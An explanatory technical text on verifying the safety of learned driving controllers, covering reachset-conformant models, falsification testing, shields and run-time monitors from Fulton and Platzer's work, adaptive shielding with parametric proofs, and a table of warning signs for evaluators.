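The proof requires a reachset-conformant model. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) defines this as a model whose set of possible outputs contains the real system's set of possible outputs at every time step of every possible test case. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that safety then follows if the predicted set never overlaps an unsafe region.

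Engineers can't compute everything a real car might do, so they compare the predictions with measurements. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) requires each test record to include the starting state and operating mode, the commands, and the measured outputs with their times. The software then searches for the smallest predicted sets that still contain every measurement, because larger sets would make a checker more restrictive than necessary.

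For example, suppose a braking test uses an ego vehicle that has the reference values and can decelerate at no more than 8 m/s². If it is travelling at 30 m/s when the lead vehicle starts to brake, the model implies that it will travel between 44 m and 55 m in the next two seconds, so a measured distance of 56 m would show that the model is wrong.

That single measurement doesn't show which value to correct. The car may have braked at only 5.1 m/s², which would raise the safe distance from 39.1 m to 53 m, or it may have taken 0.59 s to respond, which would raise the distance to 42.6 m. Measurements throughout the stop would distinguish the two.

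Engineers can test the traffic model in the same way, by replaying recorded traffic and checking that each vehicle stays inside its predicted area. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* notes that such tests can confirm conformance only for the recorded samples. If the vehicles in 10,000 independent recordings all stay inside their predicted areas, up to 0.03% of similar movements could still fall outside. The checker on the road must also predict at least as cautiously as the software used in the conformance test. If a developer replaces the checker with a faster version that predicts smaller areas, the developer must repeat the test.

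### Searching for counterexamples

Random tests rarely produce the worst case, so engineers also search for it deliberately, a method called falsification. They score each simulated run by how close it came to a violation, for instance by the smallest margin by which the gap exceeded the safe distance. The search software then changes the starting gap, the speeds or the moment of braking to lower the score. For a car that decides once a second, the search would soon move the lead vehicle's braking to just after a decision, when almost a full second remains before the next one.

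*Slow Down, Move Over* describes a simpler test that starts at the boundary. The lead vehicle brakes while the rear car's faulty controller accelerates as hard as its rules allow. A monitor derived from the verified RSS model raised an alarm when the controller accelerated for one time step too many, at which point braking would still have prevented the crash.

The alarm also helps to locate the fault behind a collision. The controller broke the model's rules if an alarm came first, and the model itself is wrong if there was no alarm. The paper leaves automated searches with these monitors to future work.

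When the problem is small enough, researchers can test every starting state. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, did this for a learned cruise control with two cars. The agent could brake, accelerate or hold its speed relative to the car ahead. They trained it with and without a shield derived from a verified model, then ran each policy from 12,848 starting states, excluding those from which even full braking would end in a crash.

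| Training | Crashed | Lost the lead car | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, with shield | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 steps, without shield | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 steps, with shield | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 steps, without shield | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

Zero crashes is stronger evidence here than it would be in a random test, because the researchers tested every starting state on their grid. The result doesn't cover states between the grid points or traffic with more than two cars.

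An evaluator who read only the crash column of Fulton and Platzer's table would miss that the shielded agent avoided crashes mainly by dropping back. After 100,000 steps, it lost the lead car from 96% of starting states, compared with 18% for the agent without a shield. This contradicts the paper's text, in which Fulton and Platzer write that the shielded agent fell behind less often. The shielded agent followed steadily more often than the other agent, but still from fewer than 4% of the states.

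For larger problems, the search can use a learning agent. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) cites a method by Akazaki and colleagues that uses deep reinforcement learning to find defects in models of physical systems.

### How often the fallback engages

A false assumption about braking causes harm mainly when the car needs its fallback, so the rate of resulting crashes depends on how often the fallback engages. If it engages once every 100 km, and one engagement in 10,000 ends in a collision because an assumption is false, the car has one such collision per million kilometres. If a retrained policy drives closer to the limit and needs the fallback every 10 km, the rate rises to one per 100,000 km, even though the proof and the fallback haven't changed.

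The company should therefore remeasure the engagement rate after each training round. For each engagement, it should record the reason, the gap at that moment and the braking the car achieved, so that the engagement also serves as a conformance test.

If the fallback never engages during testing, the policy may be very careful, or the test traffic may have been too easy. Engineers can force it to engage by making a lead vehicle brake hard or by replacing the policy with random actions. After 300 forced engagements without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1% per engagement. For a car that needs its fallback every 100 km, a rate that high would mean one failure every 10,000 km. Forced tests therefore can't replace the proof, though they are good at finding mistakes.

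### Monitoring the premises while driving

A premise that held during testing can become false later, for instance when the brakes wear. A run-time monitor compares the car's measurements with the premises during the drive. In their 2018 work, Fulton and Platzer use two monitors, which the KeYmaera X software derives from the verified cruise-control model:

- The controller monitor takes the current state and a proposed action, and returns true if the verified model allows that action. It does the job of the checker.
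- The model monitor takes the previous state, the action and the current state, and returns true if the model's equations can explain the change.

Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² for 0.1 s from 30 m/s. According to the equations, its speed should then be 29.4 m/s and it should have covered 2.97 m. If its speed is 29.7 m/s, it braked at only 3 m/s², and the model monitor returns false. Real measurements never match exactly, so the designer has to allow a tolerance and include it in the proof. Otherwise, the monitor would accept small errors that the proof doesn't cover.

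While the model monitor returns true, the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. When the model monitor returns false, the agent may choose any action, even one the model classifies as unsafe. Fulton and Platzer reason that the list of safe actions came from a model that has just proved wrong, so the agent no longer has good grounds to follow it. They call this approach justified speculative control.

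The safety proof doesn't cover this phase because it assumes that the environment always behaves as the model describes. When it doesn't, an action on the list may be dangerous and one off the list may be safe, and the proof can't be used to tell which. The remaining evidence is experimental. When Fulton and Platzer changed the distance between the cars by two units with a probability of 5%, the shielded agent crashed from between three and seven of the 12,848 starting states, depending on how long it had trained. The agent without a shield crashed from more than 10,500.

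When the agent was also rewarded for returning to states that the model describes correctly, the number of crashing states fell from 41 to 34 at a disturbance level of 50%, and from three to two at 5%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

If the model fails on a public road, letting the controller choose any action would be a poor response. A designer would probably restrict the car to slowing gently and lengthening its gap to the vehicle ahead. This rule is not proven safe either, but it leaves more room for errors in the model.

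A model monitor also detects a deviation only after it has happened. If the ego vehicle follows at 39.1 m and its tyres can deliver only 3 m/s², the monitor may not detect this until the car brakes in an emergency, when it needs a gap of 119.2 m. Other deviations still leave time to react. If the lead vehicle brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the ego vehicle can still stop from a gap of 39.1 m by braking at 7 m/s² instead of 6. Monitors are therefore most useful for detecting early signs, such as a dirty camera, near-freezing temperatures or weak braking during an ordinary stop.

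An evaluator should check that a system has a model monitor. A car with only a controller monitor would keep approving actions based on a model that no longer matches actual driving conditions. According to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Fulton and Platzer's method uses both monitors, but the paper's own method does not.

### Keeping several models

Fulton and Platzer (2019) extend the proof to cases where designers don't know which model is right. The agent starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof, and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. After each step, it discards every model whose predictions don't match what happened. If one candidate is accurate, the agent never discards it, so every action the agent takes is safe under the true model.

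For example, it may be unknown whether the ego vehicle's brakes deliver 4, 5 or 6 m/s² when the controller commands 6. The controller has to start with a gap of 79.1 m, the safe distance for the weakest brakes. If a command for 6 m/s² produces exactly 6 m/s², the controller can discard the other two braking models and reduce the gap to 39.1 m. It can also choose safe actions to rule out models, which lets it drop unnecessary restrictions sooner.

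In a cruise-control simulation with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, the new method had no safety violations, while the 2018 method crashed 204 times over 1,000 training episodes. The error stayed constant within each episode, which suited the new method. But on a real road, a car could discard its wet-road model on dry asphalt and then need it on a wet bridge. One variant of the method restores all the models at the start of each new task, and a car could do the same whenever the road or weather changes.

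The guarantee fails if none of the candidate models is accurate, and the agent may then discard them all. The published algorithm allows an action if it is safe under every remaining model, so when no models remain, it allows every action. A designer should add a rule for this case, such as slowing down. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitoring conditions into Python by hand for their simulations. They mention that a verified way to do this exists, and designers of a real car should use it.

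### Adaptive shielding

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, replace the list of models with a single proof that contains unknown quantities. In one example, a train has to stop before a fixed point. Its actual acceleration is θ·u + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The proof uses only bounds on them. If B is the hardest braking the train can command, it is sure to brake at no less than:

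θ_low·B − φ_high

Here θ_low is the lower bound on θ, and φ_high is the upper bound on φ. The shield lets the train accelerate only if it could still stop in time at this rate, and the fallback is full braking. As the train measures its own acceleration, the bounds tighten and the shield lets it accelerate in more situations.

In the reference case, with B at 6 m/s² and φ at zero, a θ_low of 0.5 guarantees 3 m/s² and requires a gap of 119.2 m. The required gap falls to 59.1 m at a θ_low of 0.8 and to 43.3 m at 0.95.

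Because measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose the acceleration readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and the designer accepts an error probability of one in a million. A single reading then needs a margin of 2.4 m/s², but the average of 100 independent readings needs only 0.24 m/s². The software adds up the error probabilities of successive updates and stops changing the bounds once the sum reaches the total probability of failure the designer accepts. It must choose which readings to average before it has their values, since otherwise it could pick the most favourable ones.

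Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the budget, provided the real environment fits the specification. They used budgets of 10⁻³ for one experiment and 10⁻⁷ per episode for the others. For a fleet that makes a million trips a day, a budget of 10⁻⁷ per trip would permit one failure every ten days on average.

No shielded agent crashed in the experiments with trains, a robot and aircraft. In the aircraft experiment, agents without a shield crashed an average of 987 times during training and 25 times during testing. The adaptive shield barely reduced performance, with an average reward of 6.6 compared with 6.7 without a shield, while a shield with fixed bounds reduced it to 4.5. In one train experiment, agents without a shield crashed about 103 times during training but never during testing, so counting only test crashes would not have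 distinguished them from the shielded agents.

Road grip is harder to handle than the train's acceleration, because gentle braking reveals little about the maximum grip available. Feng and colleagues have a version of the bound for quantities that vary along the track, such as its slope. This bound loosens as the train moves away from where it took the measurement. It requires a known limit on how quickly the quantity can change, but grip can drop within a metre at the edge of an icy patch.

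### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The default action never goes through the checker | Holding speed or braking may itself cause the crash |
| The collision count excludes rear impacts | The fallback may brake too hard for the traffic behind |
| The company reports "no collisions" without the number of trials | Nobody can calculate the 3/N bound |
| The tests leave out scenes in which the checker found no safe plan | A car on the road can't skip them |
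| The response time excludes the wait for the next decision | The safe distance is too short |
| Engineers validated the simulator only with an earlier policy | The new policy may cause reactions that the simulator lacks |
| The fallback never engaged during testing | Its real performance is unknown |
| No monitor compares the car's motion with the model | The checker keeps approving actions after a premise fails |
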